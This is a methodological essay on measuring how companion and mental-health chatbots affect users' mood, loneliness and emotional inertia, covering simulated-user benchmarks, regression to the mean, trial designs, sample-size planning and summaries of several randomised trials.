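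The adjustment also can't remove the effect of personality on the message itself, since a pessimistic user will still write pessimistic messages. This is simpler to solve in a simulation, because the researchers write the user's character and can test every chatbot with the same one.

The scoring was checked against existing dialogues that annotators had labelled as positive or negative. Accuracy with the adjustment was 90% in English and 75% in Chinese. The adjustment improved the accuracy of the benchmark's scoring model by 2.74 percentage points in Chinese and by 0.24 points in English, or about two of the 836 English items. GPT-4o was more accurate in both languages without any adjustment.

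The test was also easier than the task, because the researchers removed neutral items and kept only those on which all the annotators agreed. The test shows that the model can usually tell clearly positive text from clearly negative text, but not that it can detect a gradual change over 40 turns or that a chatbot with a higher score makes anyone feel better.

### Whether simulated users recover like people

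*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten sets of counselling dialogues. Its main human reference was ESConv, a collection of 1,300 chats between people seeking help and trained peer supporters. Two other sets were partly real or acted, and language models generated the rest. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled the emotion in each message.

In the human chats, 95% of help-seekers began negative and 67% ended positive. Their first clearly positive message came, on average, 56% of the way through. In some synthetic sets, chats ended positive more often than the human ones did, up to 88% of the time. In others, the simulated patients stayed distressed almost throughout. Trajectories varied less in every synthetic set than in the human chats.

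The researchers also measured how much the emotion in a counsellor's message helps predict the patient's next emotional state, once the patient's current state and the stage of the conversation are known. They expressed the result in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The result was 0.019 bits in the human chats and 0.001 in synthetic dialogues generated by GPT-4o. Even the human figure is small compared with the maximum of about 1.6 bits for three emotional states. Still, simulated patients whose feelings barely depend on the counsellor's words are poorly suited to testing which words help.

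More detailed instructions fixed part of the problem. When Gong and colleagues told GPT-4o how recovery should unfold, the first clearly positive message moved from 26% of the way through the conversation to 38%, closer to the human figure. When they told it to make the speakers respond more closely to each other, the figure rose only from 0.001 to 0.002 bits. The weakness also appeared in newer models. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none closed even 15% of the gap with the human chats.

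The crisis-line study found a related difference in how long texters stayed negative. After a negative message, simulated texters stayed negative 89.4% of the time, compared with 84.1% for real ones. These rates imply runs of about nine negative messages in the simulation and six in real chats, so an evaluator who estimated recovery time from the simulation would overestimate it by about 50%.

Both comparisons have limits. ESConv is one collection of peer-support chats between people, who may talk differently to a chatbot. In the synthetic dialogues, language models also wrote the counsellor's side, so the weak link between the speakers could come from dull counsellors as well as unresponsive patients. An evaluator could separate these explanations by having simulated users talk to human counsellors.

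### An emotional decline on a schedule

A simulator can also fix the user's emotional trajectory in advance. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users personalities based on 298 dialogues, many about wrongdoing or moral dilemmas. Each conversation went through five equal stages, in which the user tentatively described the situation, began to judge others, became angry or scornful, challenged the chatbot directly and finally restated their position with weariness or indifference.

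The researchers tested five chatbots and used GPT-4o to rate their replies. The chatbots failed more often as the user's emotion escalated. Some repeated a refusal word for word, and others answered growing anger with stock advice or offered a line of sympathy followed by a lecture. A version of Llama 3 with extra training in emotional support scored higher than the original for empathy (6.8 against 6.5 out of 10) but lower for ethical guidance (6.4 against 6.6).

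Three people also rated 70 of the dialogues. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.65 for empathy but only 0.34 for ethical guidance, so the small difference in ethical guidance is less reliable.

Because the stages follow the turn number, the user always becomes more hostile as the conversation gets longer. Chatbots may fail more in later turns because of the hostility, or because they handle long conversations badly. Adding simulated users who stay calm for the same number of turns would help separate these explanations.

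Deng and colleagues state that their simulator is not meant to replicate real users fully, and their purpose doesn't require it to. Their test makes the simulated user angrier whatever the chatbot says, and measures how the chatbot behaves. ETrajEval measures the simulated user's emotion, so its conclusions depend much more on whether the simulation is realistic.

### What a simulated user can test

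Simulated users are well suited to testing how a chatbot responds when a user's mood worsens. To compare an old and a new version, a developer can simulate the same shift from irritation to hopelessness a thousand times with each version and count how often the chatbot changes its approach, suggests contacting a friend or carries on with cheerful advice. The developer can run the test before release, and nobody has to be in distress.

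Even this kind of test can favour some models. GPT-4o played the user in ETrajEval, and a ChatGPT version of GPT-4o came second in English on both the average and ETV. It may have been good at emotional support, or messages from a closely related model may have been easier for it to answer. Repeating the test with a different model as the user would help show which. Simulated users also can't leave early. ETrajEval keeps them talking for 40 turns, whereas a real person who was bored or irritated by the chatbot might stop after five.

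A simulated user can't show whether a person feels better the next day. Dana felt better when she closed the app, but then she put off talking to her colleague, and the quarrel dragged on. A simulation of her chat would end with her score at 50. A developer could tell the model that it is now the next morning and ask how Dana feels, but the model would predict the answer from its training text, without the simulated Dana having slept or avoided her colleague.

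Such predictions could still be useful if they were accurate. To test their accuracy, researchers could randomly assign real people to several chatbots, ask them how they feel the next morning, and see whether simulated users rank the chatbots in the same order. Two chatbots would not be enough, because a random ranking would be correct half the time.

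## Separating the chatbot's effect from the mood that led to the chat

People often open a chatbot because they feel bad, and most bad moods lift without help. Mood ratings will therefore tend to be higher after a chat than before it, even if the chat had no effect.

### Why mood rises after a useless chat

Suppose a user's usual mood is 6 on a nine-point scale and φ is 0.5 from one reading to the next. They open a chat when their mood is 4, which is 2 points below their usual level. With no help at all, we expect them to be 1 point below it at the next reading. This is regression to the mean, and in the AR(1) model its expected size is:

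expected change = (1 − φ) × (usual level − starting mood)

The same user would gain 2 points after starting at 2 and lose 1 point after starting at 8. So the larger rise in valence that Quan reports for sessions that began low isn't evidence that PAIR helped, although PAIR may also have helped.

A ten-minute chat leaves little time for a mood to lift, so φ across the chat should be well above 0.5. But random error in the ratings also makes a low rating likely to be followed by a higher one, even when no time passes. If error makes up 27% of the variance, we expect someone who rates themselves 2 points below their average to be only about 1.5 points below it, and to give a rating half a point higher a moment later. *Regression to the mean* (2005) notes that the problem grows with measurement error, and also when researchers follow up only people selected for their starting score. People who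 open a companion app when they are upset select themselves for a low starting score.

Before-and-after comparisons can also hide a benefit. In the randomised trial reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), part of the benefit of an AI tool was that its users avoided a decline in well-being seen in the control group.

*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends two ways to estimate how much of a gain is regression to the mean. An evaluator can use a control group or data from periods without the chatbot. If people who felt equally bad before they had the chatbot were usually a point better an hour later, a one-point gain an hour after a chat is no more than would be expected without it.

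Even with a control group, the result can depend on how the scores are compared. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, and both groups usually score 50, but the chatbot group happens to start at 40 while the control group starts at 50. If half of any deviation from the usual level remains at the end, the chatbot group finishes at 45 and the control group at 50. The chatbot then looks 5 points better than nothing if we compare changes, and 5 points worse if we compare final scores. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* recommends predicting the final score from the group and the starting score together, which would correctly show no effect here.

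### When low mood leads to use

If people feel worse on evenings when they use a chatbot, the chatbot may be lowering their mood, their low mood may be leading them to the chatbot (reverse causation), or both. *Bidirectional associations between smartphone usage and momentary well-being in young adults* (Elmer, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) matched phone logs with mood reports from 225 people in Spain and two small Dutch samples. When people were lonelier than usual, they used their phones more over the next hour. After using their phones more than usual, they reported slightly lower mood and more loneliness. All the links were weak, with standardised coefficients between 0 and 0.08.

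Knowing the order of events helps separate the chat's effect on mood from the mood's effect on chatting, but something else may cause both the chat and the later mood. *Realizing the potential of mobile interventions for education* explains that comparing a person with themselves at different times removes the influence of anything stable, such as personality, but not of things that change.

Suppose quarrels and minor annoyances upset Dana equally often, and both lower her mood to 30. Three hours later, her mood is back up to 55 after an annoyance but only 40 after a quarrel. She opens the chatbot after 80% of quarrels and 20% of annoyances, and it has no effect on her mood. Her mood three hours after an upset will average 43 when she used the chatbot and 52 when she didn't. The chatbot appears to lower her mood by 9 points, even though her starting mood was the same every time.

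An analyst could adjust for how upset Dana was, but only if Dana reported it accurately. Randomising whether the chatbot opens solves the problem without measuring how upset she was, because quarrels will then be about equally common with and without a chat.

### Random assignment for several weeks

The most familiar design randomly assigns people to a chatbot or a control condition, so that the two groups have, on average, the same personalities, number of quarrels and regression to the mean.

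The control condition determines what the trial tests. A control group that gets nothing shows whether having the chatbot is better than not having it. An active control, such as a journal app that takes the same amount of time, shows whether the chatbot's replies add anything to writing about one's day. This choice can change the result. Bolzenkötter and colleagues found that a mindfulness exercise lowered negative affect more than background noise did, but they cite an earlier study in which a different mindfulness exercise did about as well as a closely matched guided-imagery task.

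Giving everyone the chatbot and comparing their readings before and after is cheaper than including a control group. In *Data analysis and sample size planning for intensive longitudinal intervention studies*, Liu, He and Liu (2026) found that nine of 36 intervention studies had taken this approach. They then simulated an intervention with no effect in a population whose feelings changed slightly for other reasons. With 100 people and 200 readings each, the before-and-after design gave false positives for inertia in 71% of simulations and for the average in 52%. Adding an equally large control group reduced both figures to 4%. Collecting more data made the before-and-after design worse, because the natural change became easier to detect and was still counted as an effect of the intervention.

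### Offering a chat at random moments

In a micro-randomised trial, an app repeatedly decides at random whether to offer each person something. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, participants received one of six kinds of supportive text message, or none, each day for 60 days. The system chose the message and the time of day at random and asked for a mood rating three hours later.

The recovery study proposed earlier, in which an app opens the chatbot after only some upsets, would be such a trial. Researchers should randomise only when withholding a chat is safe, and someone in crisis should always be able to get help. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs, gives a similar example in which people trying not to smoke never receive prompts while driving.

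This design suits effects over the next few hours, including recovery from an upset. It can also test short-term carry-over, using a model like the one in the mindfulness trial. If A is 1 when the app offers a chat and 0 when it doesn't, the model is:

x(t) − μ = βA + (φ + δA)(x(t−1) − μ) + error

Here β is the offer's effect on mood and δ is its effect on how much of the previous mood carries over. Bolzenkötter and colleagues suggest that their exercise may have been too short, or the 90 minutes between readings too long, to reveal a change in carry-over.

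The design is much less useful for measuring effects that build up over weeks, because a person's evenings with and without a chat share the same history of use. It estimates the difference one more offer makes to someone who is already getting offers at random, which statisticians call a causal excursion effect.

Bolzenkötter and colleagues partly got around this limitation by randomly varying how often each person received the exercise. Some received it at fewer than a fifth of their completed prompts and others at almost nine-tenths. Their sample was too small to compare these people, but a larger chatbot trial could offer chats to one group 20% of the time and to another 80%, and compare the groups after two months. Researchers could also run both kinds of trial. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* is a protocol for a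 chronic-pain version of the chatbot Wysa, with a four-week trial of two groups followed by a 12-week micro-randomised trial.

### Alternating periods and taking the chatbot away

People can also have the chatbot for two weeks and go without it for two weeks, in random order. Each person is then their own control, and according to *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, regression to the mean should be similar in both conditions. But people who join during an unusually bad spell will tend to improve more in the first period, whichever condition comes first.

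Lasting effects are a bigger problem. If a chatbot raises mood by 4 points and half of that persists into the period without it, the measured difference is only 2 points. A gap between the periods helps if the effect fades quickly. But if Dana has stopped sorting things out with her colleagues, two weeks without a chatbot may not restore the habit.

Researchers can take a companion app away from a randomly chosen group of its existing users, with their consent. Suppose these users' average mood score was 60 before they had the chatbot, 63 while using it, 55 in their first week without it and 60 a month later, while the average for people who never had it stayed at 60. The chatbot probably raised users' mood by 3 points, and the other 5 points of the 8-point drop were a temporary reaction to losing it. Comparing only the last week of use with the first week without it would wrongly attribute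 all 8 points to the chatbot's benefit. If the users had settled at 57 instead, the chatbot might have left them worse off than before.

A sudden drop in mood also makes inertia look higher if the analyst treats the whole series as one phase, for the same reason that a steady improvement does. *Assessing Health Care Interventions via an Interrupted Time Series Model* (2018) gives each phase its own average, variance and autocorrelation. The variance and autocorrelation need to be stable only within each phase, so an analyst could leave out the first week after withdrawal and compare the periods on either side.

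### Panel models when nobody randomises

Many studies only survey people a few times over several months. A random-intercept cross-lagged panel model splits each survey answer into the person's stable level and their deviation from it at that time, then uses the deviations to predict one another:

mood(t) = a × mood(t−1) + b × use(t−1) + error

use(t) = c × use(t−1) + d × mood(t−1) + error

A positive b means that people who used the chatbot more than usual later felt better than usual. A negative d means that people who felt worse than usual later used it more. The model therefore addresses stable differences between people and reverse causation, but not events that affect both use and later mood, such as a divorce that raises use in March and still lowers mood in June. Also, a measures carry-over across months, not hours or days.

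| Design | Average | Variability | Inertia | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Yes | Yes, with frequent prompts | Yes, with frequent prompts and many people | Yes, if people report upsets |
| Micro-randomised offers | Over the next few hours | Over the next few hours | Short-term carry-over only | Yes, for each upset |
| Alternating periods | Yes, if effects fade | Yes, if effects fade | Only if the periods are long | Yes, if effects fade |
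| Withdrawal | Yes, for existing users | After the first reaction passes | After the first reaction passes | Yes, if people report upsets |
| Panel surveys | Yes, but the cause is uncertain | Only with a burst of prompts at each survey | Only with a burst of prompts at each survey | Only with a burst of prompts at each survey |

### A model for changes in the average, inertia and variability

Hamaker (2017), in *Dynamic Structural Equation Modeling of Intensive Longitudinal Data*, describes a multilevel model for a randomised trial with a burst of prompts before treatment and another afterwards. The version here also lets treatment change the residual variance, as Liu and colleagues do. For person i in burst k, where k is 1 before treatment and 2 during or after it:

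x(t) = μₖᵢ + φₖᵢ(x(t−1) − μₖᵢ) + e(t), where e(t) has variance σ²ₖᵢ

Each person therefore has a usual level, an inertia and a residual variance in each burst. Three more equations describe how these change:

μ₂ᵢ − μ₁ᵢ = a₀ + a₁Gᵢ + uᵢ

φ₂ᵢ − φ₁ᵢ = b₀ + b₁Gᵢ + vᵢ

log σ²₂ᵢ − log σ²₁ᵢ = c₀ + c₁Gᵢ + wᵢ

G is 1 for people with the chatbot and 0 for the control group. a₀, b₀ and c₀ are the changes without the chatbot, perhaps because of the season or because people get used to the questions. The chatbot's average effects are a₁, b₁ and c₁, while u, v and w let each person's change differ from their group's average. The logarithm keeps the variance positive and lets us convert c₁ to a percentage change, so a c₁ of −0.2 means that the chatbot cut the residual variance by about 18%.

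The residual e(t) reflects both what happens to a person and how strongly they react to it, so a chatbot could lower σ² by making people's lives calmer or their reactions milder. Hamaker separates the two by adding people's ratings of recent events to the model. In her example, 117 people with a history of depression answered ten prompts a day for six days, before and after 56 of them had mindfulness training. The training changed their average negative affect but had no detectable effect on their inertia or reactions to events.

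Variability, instability and the half-life of an upset all follow from φ and σ², so an evaluator should not report changes in them as separate findings.

### An illustrative study

A study of whether a companion chatbot affects how people's feelings change over time could recruit adults who don't already use one and randomly assign half to the chatbot and half to a journal app. Both apps would send the same evening reminder.

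| Weeks | Condition | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | No app | 5 a day |
| 3–6 | Chatbot or journal | None |
| 7–8 | Chatbot or journal | 5 a day |
| 9–10 | No app | 5 a day |
| 14 | No app | 5 a day |

Each prompt would ask about pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and the most important event since the last prompt. The primary outcome would be a₁ for unpleasant feelings, the difference between the groups in how much their average changes from weeks 1–2 to weeks 7–8. I would choose the average because it has the best-supported link to well-being. The main secondary outcome would be b₁, the effect on inertia. The researchers would also compare recovery after reported upsets. They would use weeks 9–10 to measure the immediate reaction to losing the app, and week 14 to check whether any effects lasted.

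Estimating inertia (φ) requires the most data, so it should determine the sample size. The researchers would choose the smallest change in φ they care about, simulate thousands of trials with realistic numbers of missed prompts and dropouts, and fit the model to each one. They would increase the number of people until at least 80% of the simulated trials detected the change.

If the average φ is 0.28, participants answer 75% of prompts, the analyst ignores overnight pairs, and people's true changes in φ have a standard deviation of 0.1, a rough calculation gives the sample size needed. Detecting an effect of 0.10 on φ would take about 215 people who finish the study, and detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 860. If a fifth of participants drop out, detecting the smaller effect would mean recruiting nearly 1,100.

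Liu and colleagues' simulations look more encouraging, with a 99% chance of detecting a medium effect on inertia from 200 people with 80 readings each. But their results imply that a medium effect was a change in φ of about 0.14, half of 0.28. In an earlier version of the work, *Modeling and Sample Size Planning in Intensive Longitudinal Intervention Study Design*, Liu, He and Liu (2025) used a more realistic effect, estimated from a pilot study of students' anxiety about their appearance on social media. They found that even 400 people with 200 readings each were too few to detect the effect on inertia reliably.

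### What can go wrong during the study

The first weeks with a chatbot may be unusually enjoyable or unusually awkward. Measuring in weeks 7–8 avoids much of this novelty effect, although for some users it may last longer than six weeks. A micro-randomised trial can directly track how an effect changes as the novelty fades. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* is a protocol for such a trial, designed to test whether reminders lose their effect as people get used to them.

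Some people in the chatbot group will ignore the chatbot, and some in the journal group will use a different one. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second use a chatbot regularly, a true effect of 4 points will appear as 2. Dividing the observed difference by 0.5, the difference in usage rates, recovers the effect for people who use a chatbot because of their assignment, as long as the assignment affects mood only through that use. The main analysis should still compare everyone in their assigned groups. People who stick with a chatbot may differ from those who stick with a journal, so removing people who don't use their app would undo the randomisation.

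Researchers should also keep sending prompts to people who stop using the app. In the mindfulness trial, 28 of the 146 people recruited never started the prompts, and the researchers excluded another 27, mostly for low compliance. Losing these participants did less damage than it would here, because everyone who remained had received both the exercise and the background noise.

The chatbot itself may change during the study. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, the researchers had to retrain one of the chatbot's models partway through. Ideally, researchers should choose a model version before the trial starts and keep it throughout. When an update is unavoidable, they can give the new version only to people who join later, as *Refocusing of Attention on Positive Events Using Monitoring-Based Feedback and Microinterventions* plans to do with fixes to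 its app for pain patients. They can then report results for the two versions separately.

Finally, researchers have many measures to choose from. Pirla and colleagues examined seven, including three versions of instability. Testing all seven for pleasant and unpleasant feelings, both during use and after withdrawal, would take 28 tests. If the tests were independent and the chatbot had no effect, there would be a 76% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Because the measures overlap, the real chance would be lower, but still far above 5%. Researchers should therefore publish their primary and secondary outcomes before collecting data, and label any other result as a lead to test in a later study.

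## Randomised trials lasting weeks

Randomised trials lasting two to six weeks have produced conflicting results on whether chatbots make people less lonely, partly because their control groups differ. The control group may have nothing, a word game, another person to text or a different chatbot. Nearly all the published results are averages or slow trends, although three of the trials collected enough mood ratings to estimate day-to-day inertia in mood.

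### Compared with no chatbot

Flourish is an app in which a chatbot called Sunnie asks users how they feel, talks with them briefly and suggests activities such as a walk, a journal entry or a compliment to a friend. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* reports a trial of the app with 486 students at three American colleges. One group had the app for six weeks and was told to use it at least twice a week, while the other went without it. Both groups answered questionnaires at the start and after two, four and six weeks.

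At week six, students with the app reported positive affect 0.33 standard deviations higher than the control group's, which would put the average app user at about the 63rd percentile of the control group. The app had no significant effect on negative affect, depression, anxiety or stress. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, slightly faster in the app group.

The evidence for these benefits is fairly weak. The trial tested trends in 12 outcomes, and the six significant ones had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. None stays significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests, although the difference in positive affect at week six is stronger on its own (p = 0.002). Students knew whether they had the app. Two of the researchers worked for the company that makes it, and a third held shares. Because the control group had nothing new to do, the trial can't separate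 the effect of talking to Sunnie from the effect of the activities.

Therabot is a chatbot designed to treat mental illness. In a 2025 trial, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College gave it for four weeks to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Symptoms fell considerably more in the Therabot group, and the difference remained at eight weeks. These participants had more symptoms that could improve than the general group of students in the Flourish trial, which may be why this trial found an effect on depression and that one didn't. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which may affect how they rate their symptoms.

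A meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials of mental health chatbots found that the chatbots reduced symptoms in the short term but had no significant long-term effect. This doesn't prove that the benefits disappear, because dropout makes long-term estimates less precise, and a waiting list can't serve as a long-term comparison once the people on it get the chatbot.

### Compared with another activity

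In two trials, the control group had its own daily activity. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants completed surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, and 155 finished the study.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. But each group had fewer than 80 people, so the trial would probably have missed a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. All the effects reported for Flourish were smaller than that.

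Replika users did report a stronger desire for company and support on days 7 and 14, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 in the word-game group. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a desire to connect with other people, but the questions covered only whether participants wanted company, support or someone to talk to, so some may have been thinking of Replika.

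Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had affected their relationships more, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation was weaker in the word-game group, at 0.33. Seeing a word game as humanlike seems unlikely to affect relationships, so part of the link probably comes from how people answer questionnaires.

Among participants who replied to a follow-up four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. Replika evidently isn't very habit-forming for people who were paid to try it, but people who seek out a companion may respond differently.

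In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to the University of British Columbia's announcement, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in that group and about 2% in each of the others.

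PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that negative mood fell immediately after texting the chatbot Sam, much as it did after texting a student. An evaluator with only the ratings taken around the chats might have concluded that the chatbot was about as good as a person.

The human partners had an advantage over the chatbot because two first-semester students can meet and become friends. Texting a stranger in another city might reduce loneliness less. The trial had about 100 students in each group, so it could also have missed a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations between the chatbot and the journal.

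### One version of a chatbot against another

The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues had 981 participants in nine groups, who sent more than 300,000 messages. Each person used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and talked about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. There was no group without a chatbot. Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, socialisation, emotional dependence or problematic use.

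People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how long to spend on it, so this comparison was not randomised. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the associations were also small.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another result from the same 981 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with.

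| Assigned topic | Would choose AI before | Would choose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The conversation topic changed whom people wanted to confide in but had no detectable effect on their loneliness. The share who would choose a human fell by 10 percentage points in the personal group and by less than 2 in the non-personal group.

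However, the personal and non-personal groups already differed by 11 points at the start. If each had about 327 people, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand trials. The exclusions may explain it. The final analysis left out 1,558 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, many for missing daily tasks or hardly using the chatbot. People who dislike confiding in an AI may have been more likely to give up if that was their task, which would have left the personal group keener on AI.

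The shift in preference is probably real, because Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences and the gap between the groups widened, whereas regression to the mean would have narrowed it. The exclusions are a bigger problem for the finding that the topic had no effect on loneliness. If personal conversations upset some people enough to make them quit, those conversations would look harmless among the people who remained.

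### How warm the chatbot is

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot's behaviour encouraged a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. With it they made five versions of Llama 3.1, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed close interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or politics.

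Participants rated their valence and arousal before and after every chat. After adjusting for mood beforehand, Kirk and colleagues found that valence after a chat was 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm versions than with the cold ones. The lift from the warm versions shrank by 0.12 points per session, a significant decline. With the cold versions, mood after a chat fell by 0.04 points per session, which was not significant. These two results do not establish that the declines differ, and the figures suggest that the difference between them is of borderline significance.

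The momentary lift did not lead to better emotional health, as measured by a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being. After four weeks, the difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This rules out all but very small effects, which the smaller trials couldn't do.

People nevertheless grew more attached to the warm versions. They reported feeling 6 points sadder, out of 100, when conversations ended, and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version and weaker with the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than the version that produced the most attachment, but found that models were getting warmer each year.

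People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. A developer who chose between these models using ratings of a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much users would prefer the warm one a month later.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder to leave it, which they treat as a sign of dependency. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. Because 41% liked the chatbot less over time and 68% became sadder to leave it, about 28% would show both trends even if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

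People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether emotional conversations did harm, the researchers compared both groups with a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The politics group did better than the people in that study, and the emotional group did about the same. This suggests that the emotional group missed a benefit more than it was harmed, although the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random.

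### Taking ChatGPT away

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and practical tasks. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and recorded any ChatGPT messages participants sent when they were supposed to be abstaining.

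Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). That would move the average person only from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person. Two weeks after participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02). Abstaining had no significant effect on emotional state at either point.

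Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they would previously have asked ChatGPT. The effect could plausibly last, since someone who has got back into the habit of asking a colleague for help might keep doing it once they can use the chatbot again.

Participants knew they were abstaining, and many could probably guess the researchers expected them to become more sociable. The daily surveys also asked how many people they had talked to and how long they had socialised. Both may have led them to see more people, or to count more of their interactions as conversations. The one-day control group reduces this problem, since its members also gave up AI and answered the same questions. But abstaining for two weeks is a much stronger reminder of the study's purpose than abstaining for a day.

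In the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI less than the control group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the difference in time spent was only 0.11 standard deviations and not significant. The usage data vary a lot and cover fewer people, so they don't contradict the self-reports, but participants may have overstated how much they had changed their use.

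People reported less loneliness but did not report feeling better. If they had simply given the answers that seemed desirable, they would probably have reported both, so this is some evidence that the fall in loneliness is real. However, they may have found it easier to believe that abstaining made them more sociable than that it made them happier.

People who abstained for two weeks also earned an $80 bonus, while the control group earned $5.71. The extra $74 could have improved their mood, whether by paying for a few evenings out or by making them more cheerful about going without ChatGPT. More people dropped out of the control group, with 74% completing the final survey compared with 86% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the difference in dropout, but no adjustment can fully account for reasons for dropping out that they did not measure.

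The trial therefore estimates the effect of knowingly giving up AI for pay. That estimate is useful to someone considering a break, who would also know they were taking one. It is weaker evidence about whether ChatGPT's replies make people lonely. To separate the two effects, researchers could pay a control group the same amount to give up something else for two weeks, such as online shopping, and check the reports of socialising against phone records. Blinding would still be impossible, but both groups would have a similar reason to expect a benefit.

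### Why the trials seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Suppose the trial by Li and colleagues had included students who did nothing, and their loneliness had stayed the same. The chatbot would then have reduced loneliness by 2 percentage points more than doing nothing, by the same amount as a journal, and by 7 points less than a fellow student. Depending on the comparison they chose, researchers could have reported that the chatbot helped, made no difference or did worse.

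The trials also change people's use of AI by very different amounts. Ten extra minutes of Replika a day leaves plenty of time for friends. Taking every AI assistant away from someone who relies on them for work could change whom they talk to all day. A third of the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had already used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, so the study chatbot may have added to what they already used. A small increase in AI use could well have no effect on loneliness even if giving up AI altogether reduces it.

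The trials' results may also differ because of what each chatbot encourages people to do. Flourish suggests that users compliment a friend or have a meaningful conversation, and its users became slightly less lonely than the control group. Sam instead offered support within the chat. No trial has compared the two kinds of chatbot directly.

Another difference is whether participants wanted a chatbot. In two experiments with 944 people, Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. The AI got better ratings than the stranger for empathy and enjoyment only from people who had asked for an AI. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted an AI. Trials that give everyone a chatbot include many people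 who would never have chosen one, so they may underestimate how much it helps people who would.

If getting the partner they wanted makes people rate the same replies as more empathetic, it may also make them report a better mood just after a chat. The effect would be strongest in studies of people who picked their own companion app.

Loneliness and mood can change separately. Texting Sam improved students' mood but didn't reduce their loneliness, while giving up ChatGPT reduced loneliness but had no detectable effect on mood. The warm versions of Llama improved mood after each chat but not emotional health after a month. An evaluator therefore can't substitute a mood rating for a loneliness questionnaire, or the reverse.

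### Which trials could show inertia, instability or recovery

None of the results above is an estimate of inertia, instability or recovery time. The table shows which of these three measures researchers could still calculate from the data.

| Trial | Affect ratings per person | Inertia and instability | Recovery from an upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish | 4, two weeks apart | No | No |
| Therabot | None, only symptom questionnaires | No | No |
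| Guingrich and Graziano | None, only surveys about loneliness and social needs | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Ratings around chats | Very roughly, if students gave them daily | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Up to 56, before and after daily chats | From day to day, for whole groups | Only if it takes days |
| Kirk and colleagues | Up to 40, before and after weekday chats | From day to day, for whole groups | Only if it takes days |
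| Zhao and colleagues | 11 daily reports and 5 surveys | From day to day, for whole groups | Only if it takes days |

The 32-trial meta-analysis pooled symptom scores, so it can't fill the gap. Flourish asks users how they feel at each check-in, which would give about 20 ratings per person at three or four days a week. But users chose when to check in, and the control group didn't have the app, so these ratings can't show whether the app changed anything.

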